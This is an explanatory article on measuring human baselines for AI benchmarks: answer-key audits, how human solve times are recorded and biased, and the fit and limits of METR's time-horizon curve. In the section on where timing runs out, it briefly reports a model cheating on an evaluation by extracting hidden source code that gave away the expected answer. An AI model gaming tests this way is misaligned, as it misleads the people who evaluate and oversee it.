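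Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested the claim more thoroughly in a simulation study, *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. The simulated annotators made random errors and also differed in the underlying rules they applied. A model trained on their labels could agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agreed with each other, if the model was reasonably well suited to the pattern it had to learn. This can happen because random errors in different directions partly cancel out over many training examples, so the model can learn what the labels have in common.

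There is still a limit, but it depends on the errors in the answer key. The next table shows how often test-takers of different accuracy would match one annotator, or the majority vote of several, if each annotator is independently right 80% of the time.

| Test-taker's true accuracy | Match with one annotator | Match with a vote of three | Match with a vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.0% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
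| 90% | 74.0% | 81.7% | 85.4% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |

Each row describes the same test-taker. The match improves from left to right because a majority vote cancels some of the annotators' individual mistakes, making it a less noisy target. Under these assumptions, a vote of five is wrong 5.8% of the time, close to the 6% at the start of this section.

Comparing a machine's agreement with a majority to the agreement between two individuals is therefore misleading. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, November 2026), a paper on image generators, shows how much measured agreement depends on whether the machine is compared with a majority or an individual. In the study, an AI model judged how well images matched a description, using a three-point scale. To check its ratings, four people rated 168 of the same images. The researchers measured agreement with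 weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.531. The judge's kappa with the majority of the four people was 0.729, higher than for any pair of people, but its kappa with each person was between 0.532 and 0.581, about the same as people had with each other. The judge's ratings were identical in both calculations, so the higher kappa came from comparing them with the majority.

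Xu and colleagues also give a fairer comparison. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.698 with the average of all four people, while each person's correlated at between 0.587 and 0.657 with the average of the other three. An average of four is slightly less noisy than an average of three, but allowing for that would lower the judge's figure only to about 0.68. The judge seems to have been at least as consistent with the group as a typical member was. However, the researchers picked the images to cover the range of the judge's scores evenly, which may have raised its correlation.

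A judge that agrees closely with a group can still be biased in particular comparisons. On 40 further prompts, the judge rated images made from a reference description 0.38 points higher than images made from the generator's own reasoning. Two people who rated the same images put the difference at 0.03. Taking a majority vote or an average reduces random noise in the human ratings but doesn't correct a systematic error in the judge.

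### What audits of answer keys have found

In an audit, people check the answer key. After the annotators on AGORA answered 33 of their 40 questions correctly, they worked through all 40 again with the reference reasoning and confirmed every answer in the key. By this check, the seven misses were the annotators' mistakes.

However, the check was not blind. Guo and colleagues had the annotators follow the reasoning that produced the key, so they could confirm that it led to the stated answer but were less likely to notice another valid reading of the question. The annotators found no errors in 40 answers, but with a sample that small, the Wilson interval for the error rate extends to about 9%. The audit makes it unlikely that the key is badly wrong, but it couldn't rule out an error rate of 6%.

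Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave ten existing benchmarks to new participants for a position paper, *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, and reported significant flaws in how the tasks and labels had been designed. They argue that tests of human-like thinking need labels that people have validated, and that researchers should record how much people's answers vary.

When most people disagree with the answer key, whether the key is wrong depends on the question. If the key is supposed to record what people would infer about a character's feelings, and most people infer something else, the key is wrong. If the question has a provable answer, a large majority against the key is only a reason to check it again. For example, the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 5 cents, even if most people say 10.

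For technical questions, the checkers need to be experts. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physics faculty and graduate researchers to audit six benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors, they attributed 194 to faulty questions or keys, 95 to faulty grading and only 19 to the model. One grading program gave no credit for $\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}$ because the key had $\frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$, which is the same quantity. A person who wrote the answer that way would also have lost the mark.

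On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. Most of this rise, and perhaps all of it, came from dropping questions. The experts removed 86 of the original 202 questions as faulty, and they reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. If the model had scored zero on those 86 and the same as before on the rest, removing them would have raised its score to 82.3% without any change in its answers.

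The correction is still valid, because a faulty question shouldn't count against anyone. But the audit covered only questions the model had failed, so it missed faults in the ones the model had passed, including any where the model got undeserved credit for matching a wrong key.

The audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of solids and other condensed matter, is more convincing because the experts checked every question. They repaired 29, dropped one and left the other 20 unchanged. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on almost the same problems. Ansari and colleagues warn that the repairs involved expert judgment, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

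Corrections like these also affect human baselines. If researchers fix a key and rescore only the model, the human score still counts correct answers as wrong. If they drop questions that the model failed, they should drop the same ones from the human score, although the model's results still determine which questions remain. Rescoring people requires their individual answers, which were never published for many benchmarks.

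An answer key becomes harder to trust as models approach the level of the people who write it, because a mismatch is then less likely to be the model's mistake. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers revealed two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions. For those two, the key accepts each convention the models used.

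No separate group of people took this test, so it has no human baseline. The specialists wrote the solutions used as the key, so they would score 100% on their own problems even if some of their answers were wrong. Chandra and colleagues warn that other ambiguities may remain undetected. If a model and a specialist made the same unstated assumption, comparing their answers would not reveal it.

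## How is human solve time measured, and what distorts it?

A correct answer counts the same toward an accuracy score whether it took ten seconds or three hours. Solve times show how much work each question takes. But they are harder to collect than answers, because people take breaks, guess and give up, and researchers have to decide how to handle those cases.

### What the clock should include

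Suppose someone spends 20 seconds reading a question, 30 seconds finding the answer and 10 seconds typing it. The solve time is 60 seconds, but some studies would record only 30. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced HST-Bench, which has 753 web-search and coding tasks with human solution times. The table compares HST-Bench's timing rules with METR's rules for two sets of tasks, HCAST and SWAA. HCAST tasks are software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. SWAA tasks are single steps that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to hold a password.

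| | HST-Bench | SWAA | HCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | After the person has read the question | After the general instructions, before the question | Before the person reads the instructions |
| Clock stops | When the person finds the answer, or has run the finished code | When the person gives a response | When the person submits the work |
| Timekeeper | The annotator, with a stopwatch | A purpose-built web app | METR's usual testing software |
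| Average | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Geometric mean |

Solve time should include everything if it is meant to measure how much human labour a task takes. To measure how hard the reasoning is, it makes sense to exclude general instructions and the mechanics of submitting, but usually not the time spent reading the question, because working out what a question asks is often part of the reasoning. HST-Bench's annotators had to read each question slowly and carefully before starting the stopwatch, and they could hardly avoid thinking about it while they read. For a question with a recorded time of four seconds, much of the thinking may have happened before timing began.

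Fixed overhead distorts solve times most on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 METR attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. If one task takes 2 minutes of work and another takes 8, adding 4 minutes of overhead to each gives recorded times of 6 and 12 minutes. The second task then appears to be twice as long as the first, although it takes four times as much work.

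On tasks that last hours, people also stop to eat or answer messages. Researchers can ask them to pause the clock, or try to infer from their activity when they took breaks. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), in which people searched a real computer network for weaknesses, counted time as active if the person had typed something within a three-minute window. This excludes lunch breaks, but also ten minutes spent reading a manual or thinking. Active time did not correlate with success in the study.

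### Mean, median and geometric mean

Solve times for a single task are usually lopsided, with a few very long values, because they cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. They are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, so taking twice as long as the typical person is about as common as taking half as long.

Suppose five people solve a problem in 4, 6, 8, 12 and 60 minutes. The arithmetic mean is 18 minutes, which is longer than four of the five people took. The median, or middle value, is 8 minutes. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five times multiplied together:

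$$\sqrt[5]{4 \times 6 \times 8 \times 12 \times 60} \approx 10.7$$

Averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back also gives the geometric mean. If the slowest person had taken 120 minutes, the arithmetic mean would rise from 18 to 30 minutes, the geometric mean would rise only to 12.3, and the median would stay at 8.

For log-normal times, the median and the geometric mean both estimate the time of a typical person. The geometric mean is more precise because it uses all the data. With five people, the median's typical error is about 20% larger on a logarithmic scale. The median is safer if the longest time may be a mistake, such as a clock left running overnight. The arithmetic mean is the right figure for a budget, because the total paid time for 100 people is 100 times their arithmetic mean.

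METR (2026) estimates that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise its average task lengths by about 25%. In a large set of log-normal times, a 25% gap between the two means implies that about two-thirds of people finish within a factor of two of the median. METR has only a few times per task, and small samples narrow the gap, so the real spread is probably wider. Even if the spread were only a factor of two, the geometric mean of four people's times would have a 95% confidence interval from about half the measured value to about double.

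### How METR times people

METR has made the best-known effort to measure how long tasks take people and to judge AI models by those times. Its 2025 study drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

For HCAST, METR used the recorded sessions and the bonuses for success and speed described earlier, and gave each person a target score. METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. The rest included failures, attempts on tasks the study didn't use, and attempts with problems such as forbidden AI tools, so 286 out of 460 isn't the success rate. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. Timed tasks averaged fewer than four successes each, so individual lengths are imprecise.

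For RE-Bench, METR fixed the time people had instead of measuring how long they needed to reach a particular score. People had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR counted each task as eight hours long and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours on it.

METR staff did the SWAA tasks because the usual testing software adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, too much for a two-second task. Three or four people did each task, and 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. They had one try at each multiple-choice task. On fill-in-the-blank tasks, they could keep trying until they were right or chose to skip, and the clock kept running.

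These times depend on who did the work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that describes its current method, METR says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert needs, because a professional doing similar work in their own job would know much more about the project. The contractors who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers are an extreme case. METR also thinks top engineers would be faster than its contractors. Leaving out failed attempts distorts the times in the other direction, making them too short.

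### People who give up

The people who would need longest on a task are also the most likely to abandon it. If researchers average only successful attempts, they leave those people out and underestimate how long the task takes.

Suppose five people attempt a task. Three finish, after 20, 30 and 45 minutes. The other two quit after 40 and 60 minutes, but would have finished in a total of 120 and 240 minutes. The geometric mean of the three successful times is 30 minutes, but it would have been 60 minutes if everyone had finished.

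Counting the quitting times as if they were finishing times raises the geometric mean only to 36.5 minutes. This is still too low, because someone who quits after 40 minutes needs more than 40 minutes, not exactly 40. Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, uses such a time as a lower bound. It works through the example as follows:

1. After 20 minutes, one of the five people finishes, so 80% are unfinished.
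2. After 30 minutes, one of the remaining four finishes. The unfinished share is now three-quarters of 80%, or 60%.
3. After 40 minutes, someone quits. The unfinished share stays at 60%, but only two people are still working.
4. After 45 minutes, one of those two finishes, which halves the unfinished share to 30%.

The unfinished share first falls below half at 45 minutes, so the estimated median is 45 minutes. The median of the five true times is also 45, whereas the median of the successes alone is 30. With so few people, the exact match is partly luck. Estimating the geometric mean requires assuming a shape for the distribution. A log-normal fit gives about 43 minutes, still well short of 60, because the data contain little information about how much longer the quitters would have needed.

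Survival analysis also assumes that people who quit would have finished at about the same rate as those who were still working. This is reasonable for someone whose internet connection fails, but someone who quits because they are stuck probably needs longer than the others. If so, the estimated solve time is still too low, though usually closer to the true value than the average of successful attempts.

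METR didn't use survival analysis, which it says would have increased its task lengths. It left out failed attempts because many seemed to have little to do with how long a task takes. Some people lacked the right expertise, and some seem to have got bored or been interrupted. Others had a financial reason to guess quickly or give up early. These are good reasons to distrust the quitting times, but leaving out the failures still biases the estimates, as METR acknowledges.

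The bias is probably worst on the longest tasks, where the success rate was often below 50%. If most people quit, the unfinished share may never fall below half, and even survival analysis can't give a median without assuming a shape for the distribution. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* also questions the human times because METR in effect stopped most people after eight hours. A cut-off can have a large effect. Suppose a task has a true median of eight hours and two-thirds of people would finish within a factor of two of that. If no one quits before the cut-off, half succeed, and the geometric mean of the successful times is about 4.7 hours.

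### Quick failures on ARC-AGI-3

Failed attempts are often shorter than successful ones. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so players must discover both the goal and the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports 2,893 attempts by 486 members of the public. The median successful attempt lasted 8.1 minutes and the median unsuccessful one 5.9 minutes.

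The researchers asked players to wrap up after 20 minutes and made them stop after 30. At least half of the failures ended within six minutes, so most of those players must have given up long before the time limit. Players earned a fixed $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, which gave them a reason to drop a hard game for an easier one. The researchers excluded a few people who rushed through the games with little effort, but everyone else had the same incentive.

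The 5.9 minutes therefore measures patience under this payment scheme, and averaging it with the 8.1 minutes would not give a valid solve time. The 8.1 minutes is also distorted. It leaves out everyone who gave up, and it probably reflects the easier games more than the harder ones. It also includes time that some players spent restarting a level they had already solved, to finish it in fewer moves.

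The 30-minute limit also removes the longest times. The attempts lasted 427.9 hours in total, with a mean of 8.9 minutes and a median of 7.4. Without the limit, the gap between mean and median would probably be larger.

### Fast wrong answers and slow right ones

People can usually work faster if they accept more mistakes. Instructions and pay affect how they make this trade-off. HST-Bench's guidelines required annotators to be correct but also told them to be fast, because the aim was to measure a person's best time. Such instructions will tend to produce shorter times than instructions to check one's work.

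The bat-and-ball puzzle shows why times for right and wrong answers shouldn't be pooled. Suppose six of ten people say after 5 seconds that the ball costs 10 cents, and the other four take 40 seconds to reach the correct answer of 5 cents. The median time for all ten is 5 seconds, which is how long the wrong answer takes. The mean is 19 seconds, which matches neither group. Careless annotators would make the puzzle look even quicker to solve without making it any easier.

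Excluding the wrong answers gives a solve time of 40 seconds, but only for the people who avoided the trap. Survival analysis is less suitable here than for people who quit, because someone who submits a wrong answer thinks they have finished and wouldn't have kept working. It is safer to report the share of all participants who had answered correctly by a given time. In this example, that share is zero after 5 seconds and 40% after 40 seconds, and calculating it requires no guess about what the other six people would have done.

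Educational testers have a more elaborate solution. In 2007, the psychometrician Wim van der Linden proposed a model that estimates each person's speed and ability together, using both their answers and their times. In a common version, the probability that person $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the person's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. A separate equation describes the time $T_{ij}$ that the person takes:

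$$\ln T_{ij} = \lambda_i - s_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The term $\lambda_i$ is the time the question demands, $s_j$ is the person's speed, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is normally distributed random variation, which makes the times log-normal. If a question typically takes 10 minutes for someone with a speed of 0, it takes about 5 minutes for someone with a speed of 0.69.

A question can therefore be easy but slow, like adding up a long column of numbers, or quick but hard, like the bat-and-ball puzzle. A further layer of the model describes how speed is related to ability across people, and difficulty to time demand across questions. If faster people tend to be more able, for example, a person's times help to estimate their ability.

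*A Multidimensional Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Ability* (2018) explains that the model assumes a person who keeps to one working speed on a set of questions also has a constant accuracy. It works less well if someone starts carefully and rushes at the end. It also doesn't show how much accuracy a person would lose by hurrying, since measuring that requires testing the same person at different speeds. The fastest people may well be the most accurate, even though each of them would make more mistakes if they went faster.

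A typical human baseline has too few people to fit the full model. Three annotators may give enough answers to estimate their own speeds, but not to estimate how speed and ability are related in a population. Researchers can still publish each solve time and whether the answer was correct, so that others can pool the data later.

### HST-Bench and what agreement means

HST-Bench's annotators were paid graduates in computer science or related fields, and at least three worked independently on each newly timed task. They could search the web and read the AI-written summary at the top of the results page, but couldn't ask a chatbot, so some of the search times partly reflect the quality of those summaries. Alazraki and colleagues discarded the times for wrong answers and kept collecting until each task had at least three correct ones. As a result, a task solved by three out of three people looks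 as reliable as one solved by three out of ten, although leaving out failures biases the second much more.

HST-Bench also discarded any time more than two standard deviations from the task's average. If the standard deviation is calculated from the task's own times, this rule can't remove anything from a task with five or fewer times, even if someone left the clock running, because an extreme value raises both the mean and the standard deviation. With times of 1, 1 and 100 minutes, for example, the 100 is only about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. On such tasks, a single slow person could still distort the arithmetic mean that HST-Bench uses.

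The annotators' times agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86. This statistic compares the disagreement within tasks, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if the times were shuffled among all the tasks, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.86 is good evidence that similar annotators following the same rules would put the tasks in roughly the same order. A consistent order is mostly enough for HST-Bench, which sorts tasks into five broad groups, the shortest up to 6 seconds and the longest between 12.5 minutes and an hour.

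But alpha depends heavily on how varied the tasks are. Suppose typical times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 seconds to an hour, and we calculate alpha from the logarithms. An alpha of 0.86 then allows individual times to differ from the typical time by a factor of about 2.4. On a ten-minute task, around a third of people would take less than 4 minutes or more than 24. If the same people did only tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, with the same variation, alpha would be about 0.12. A high alpha across a wide range of tasks therefore doesn't mean that the time for any one task is precise.

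Similar solve times aren't necessarily accurate. If three graduates all start the clock after reading the problem, their times may be similar, but all will leave out the time spent reading. The graduates may also be much faster or slower than people with a different background.

HST-Bench takes some of its solve times from other sources. About 80 of the search tasks reuse times from GAIA, an earlier benchmark, and the 79 longest coding tasks use published estimates. Alazraki and colleagues timed eight of those 79, and all eight times fell within the published ranges.

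### Measured times and experts' guesses

Because long tasks are expensive to time, researchers often ask experts to estimate how long the tasks would take. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, sorts these estimates into four broad categories. METR timed people on four problems from the shortest category, "less than 15 minutes". The problems took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 32.9. Two problems estimated at one to four hours took people between two and three hours.

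The estimates for the short problems may have been right for the engineer the estimators were told to imagine, who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors were new to it, and learning unfamiliar code adds proportionally more time to a ten-minute fix than to a three-hour job. Six problems are too few to show how far off such estimates usually are, but they show that estimated and measured times can differ several-fold when one is for an engineer who knows the code and the other is for someone who doesn't.

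Solve times are most often estimated for the longest tasks, where measurements would be most useful. In the original METR study, researchers estimated times for 21 tasks from similar tasks and less strictly controlled trial runs. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed experts on just over a third of its cybersecurity tasks and warns that its estimates for the others could be too high or too low. If experts consistently misjudge long tasks, collecting more estimates won't correct the error.

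Competition records are another cheap source of solve times, but in hacking contests the published time is often that of the first team to solve a problem. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* points out that this is the fastest time in a group, not a typical expert's time, and that team members may work in parallel. If 100 teams attempted a problem and two-thirds finished within a factor of two of the median, the fastest would typically need only about a fifth of the median time.

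Researchers can also infer human times from how AI models perform. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates each task's difficulty from which models succeed at it, uses METR's tasks to convert difficulty into human time, and applies the conversion to tasks that nobody has timed. The method costs less than timing people, but it carries over any bias in METR's times. It also assumes that tasks which are harder for models take people longer, so the inferred times can't be independent evidence for that assumption.

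## Does human solve time predict which questions models get right?

Models complete a smaller share of the software tasks that take people longer. Across tasks lasting from seconds to many hours, this pattern is regular enough that METR uses human time as its scale for measuring models. But human time predicts much less reliably whether a model will complete a particular task, and it predicts very little on some other kinds of question.

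### METR's curve

METR runs each model several times on every task and counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the run has to reach a pass mark based on human results. For each model, METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's human time:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model completes a task and $t$ is the task's human solve time. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. When $t$ equals $h$, the two logarithms cancel and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 10 minutes to 20 has the same effect as going from one hour to two.

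If a model has a time horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.86, then $\log h - \log t$ for a 30-minute task is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.19, which the logistic function converts to a 77% chance of success. For an eight-hour task, the same calculation gives 23%.

The curve also gives a horizon for any other success rate. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) writes the horizon for probability $p$ as

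$$h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the model in the example, the 80% horizon is 24 minutes and the 99% horizon is about 34 seconds. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. The 99% figure comes only from the formula. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

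A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work on its own. When models complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

### A good fit with a wide scatter

Kwa and colleagues compared the logarithm of human time on each task with the success rate averaged across all their models, and found an $R^2$ of 0.83 (they round this to about 0.80 in the text). This means that a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of human time accounts for 83% of the variation in average success rate between tasks, which is a high share.

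Much of the correlation between human time and model success comes from the range of task lengths, from one second to 30 hours. Models naturally do better at picking out a shell script from four file names than at a day of programming. If tasks were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, with the same scatter throughout, the $R^2$ among tasks of 10 to 100 minutes would be only about 0.16. Most reasoning benchmarks cover a narrow range of solve times, so human time would probably predict model success much less well on them than on METR's tasks.

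METR's results for GPT-5 show the scatter. The model had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task were a coin toss for GPT-5, six runs would all give the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

So a 50% chance of success at this length mostly means that the model can do about half of such tasks. One earlier run by the same model predicts success on a particular task far better than the task's length does. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, one success raises the chance of another on the same task from 50% to 83%.

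Kwa and colleagues traced some of the remaining variation to how "messy" a task is. They scored their longer tasks on 16 messiness factors, such as whether the task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones.

The scatter also makes the published horizons less reliable, because a suite that happens to contain easy two-hour tasks will raise every model's horizon at once. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate, a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, than in any one model's horizon.

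### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

To fit its curve, METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models.

They fitted two new statistical models. The simpler one replaces the straight line with a flexible curve:

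$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1 - p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that AI model $j$ completes a task of length $t$, and $\alpha_j$ is that model's ability. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. It's a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and Nguyen and Fithian required it never to fall as time increases. If $f$ is a straight line, the formula reduces to METR's curve with one slope for all models.

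The second is an item-response model, which estimates ability and difficulty together, like van der Linden's model of test-takers. Each task's difficulty is the spline's average for tasks of that length, adjusted by one term for its family of similar tasks and another for the task itself. The model also allows for the tendency of repeated runs to have the same result. If runs were independent, the straight-line version would predict that about 60% of sets of runs are unanimous, but 83% were.

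Nguyen and Fithian compared these with the straight-line version by repeatedly fitting all three models on four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the remaining fifth. On average, both new models predicted better than the straight-line version on all twelve accuracy measures tested.

The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people ten times as long are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are the same distance on METR's chart.

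For example, a model that completes 49% of 3-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks has a 50% time horizon of under 3 minutes. If its success rate rose by four percentage points at every task length, its horizon would increase to 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian don't establish why the relationship flattens there. One possible reason is that reading instructions and submitting take up a large share of METR's recorded times for short tasks. If that share varies from task to task, recorded time is a noisy measure of the work each task takes, and that noise hides part of any real relationship. The tasks may also differ in some way nobody has identified.

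The correction improved accuracy mostly for older models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, all three methods give nearly the same curve. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

They also found that METR's horizons match their estimates of ability, $\alpha_j$, almost perfectly once both are on the same scale ($R^2$ of 0.996), a closer match than with their corrected time horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a very good record of each model's ability at these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

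### What errors in the human times do to the curve

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are accurate, although 29% of them are experts' estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined what happens if the times are wrong.

METR treats each task's human time as exact. Including the uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals for time horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts as well as successful ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

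The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because multiplying every human time by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number, which doesn't change the growth rate. Only an error that varies with task length can change it. ErnestScribbler mentions one that the available data can't test. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the others. METR would then underestimate the newest models' horizons more than the older models', and real growth would be faster than it reports.

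### People have a time horizon too

METR applied the same calculation to its own annotators, using the share of attempts that succeeded at each task length. The annotators' 50% time horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours.

This is possible even though the scale is human time, because METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts alone. If two people finish a task in four hours and six others fail, METR counts it as a four-hour task with a human success rate of 25%.

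METR thinks 1.5 hours greatly understates what people can do, because its payment scheme gave participants a reason to give up on difficult tasks. An employee who has to finish a job would keep going, ask for help or learn what they didn't know.

Critics reply that models should be compared with the reliability METR measured in people. If a model completes 40% of eight-hour tasks and 30% of the annotators' attempts at them succeed, the model's time horizon is less than eight hours even though it does better than the annotators. By the critics' standard, OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already passed METR's annotators in 2025.

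The critics are right about the comparison with those annotators. A time horizon isn't the task length at which models start to do worse than people, and comparing the two fairly requires the human success rate on the same tasks as well as the human time. But METR's explanation is also convincing, so a time horizon above 1.5 hours is weak evidence that a model is more reliable than people who have a good reason to finish. To test that, researchers would have to pay people in a way that never rewards quitting.

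### Where human timing runs out

The method needs tasks that the best models often fail, and METR is running short of them. It enlarged its task suite in January 2026, but a month later described the new suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Most of the longest tasks in that suite also have only estimated human times. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

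The difficulty is partly mathematical. If a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks and there are few longer ones, its 50% horizon lies beyond most of the data and depends heavily on the slope. The horizon would be 40 hours with the slope of 0.86 from the earlier example, but 25 hours with a slope of 1.2. When a model rarely fails, there is little evidence for choosing between these slopes.

Cheating by models adds another uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated runs with cheating.

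Timing people on much longer tasks would be very expensive. If half of all attempts at a 40-hour task fail, and failures last as long as successes, researchers need to pay for about 240 hours of work to time three successful attempts. The total hours people worked in METR's 2025 study would cover about ten such tasks.

A commenter on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that most work that takes people more than 16 hours isn't self-contained. Such work relies on colleagues and knowledge of the project, so standalone tasks become less typical of real work as they get longer. The commenter suggests alternatives, such as AI judges that estimate how long a task would take or data from observing real work, but accepts that many of the new measures wouldn't be in human hours.

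METR published its most recent update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that models' abilities in AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

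A horizon of a week is only as accurate as the estimated human times behind it. If those estimates were too high or too low by up to a factor of three, the true horizon could be between just under two working days and three weeks. The finding of rapid growth is more reliable, because the growth rate would be the same if all the estimates were off by the same factor.

The new tasks also suggest that length isn't the only thing that makes work hard for models. Newsroom America reports that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, a job that doesn't need to take a week. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, though the newest models came closer to an acceptable standard than those of a year before. The difficulty of such work for models may depend more on whether a computer can check the answer than on how long a person needs.

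### Project Euler and the choice of solvers

Project Euler is a website of mathematics problems that usually require programming, each with a single numerical answer. It's closer to a reasoning benchmark than METR's software tasks are. The site publishes how long after each problem's release the fastest users submitted the right answer. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, matched these times with 3,840 attempts by AI systems on 50 recent problems. They used the geometric mean of the five fastest times as the human time for each problem.

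Models failed more often on problems that took these people longer. GPT-5.4's 50% horizon, estimated by fitting METR's curve, was 4.3 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.1 hours. The interval is wide because GPT-5.4 solved 89% of its attempts and only three or four problems took people longer than 4.3 hours.

The horizon depends even more on whose times count as the human time.

| Solvers counted on each problem | Average human time | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
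|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest 1 | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Fastest 5 | 26 minutes | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Fastest 10 | 37 minutes | 7.2 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Fastest 20 | 63 minutes | 17.9 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Fastest 50 | 195 minutes | 107 hours | 37.5 hours | 44.9 hours |

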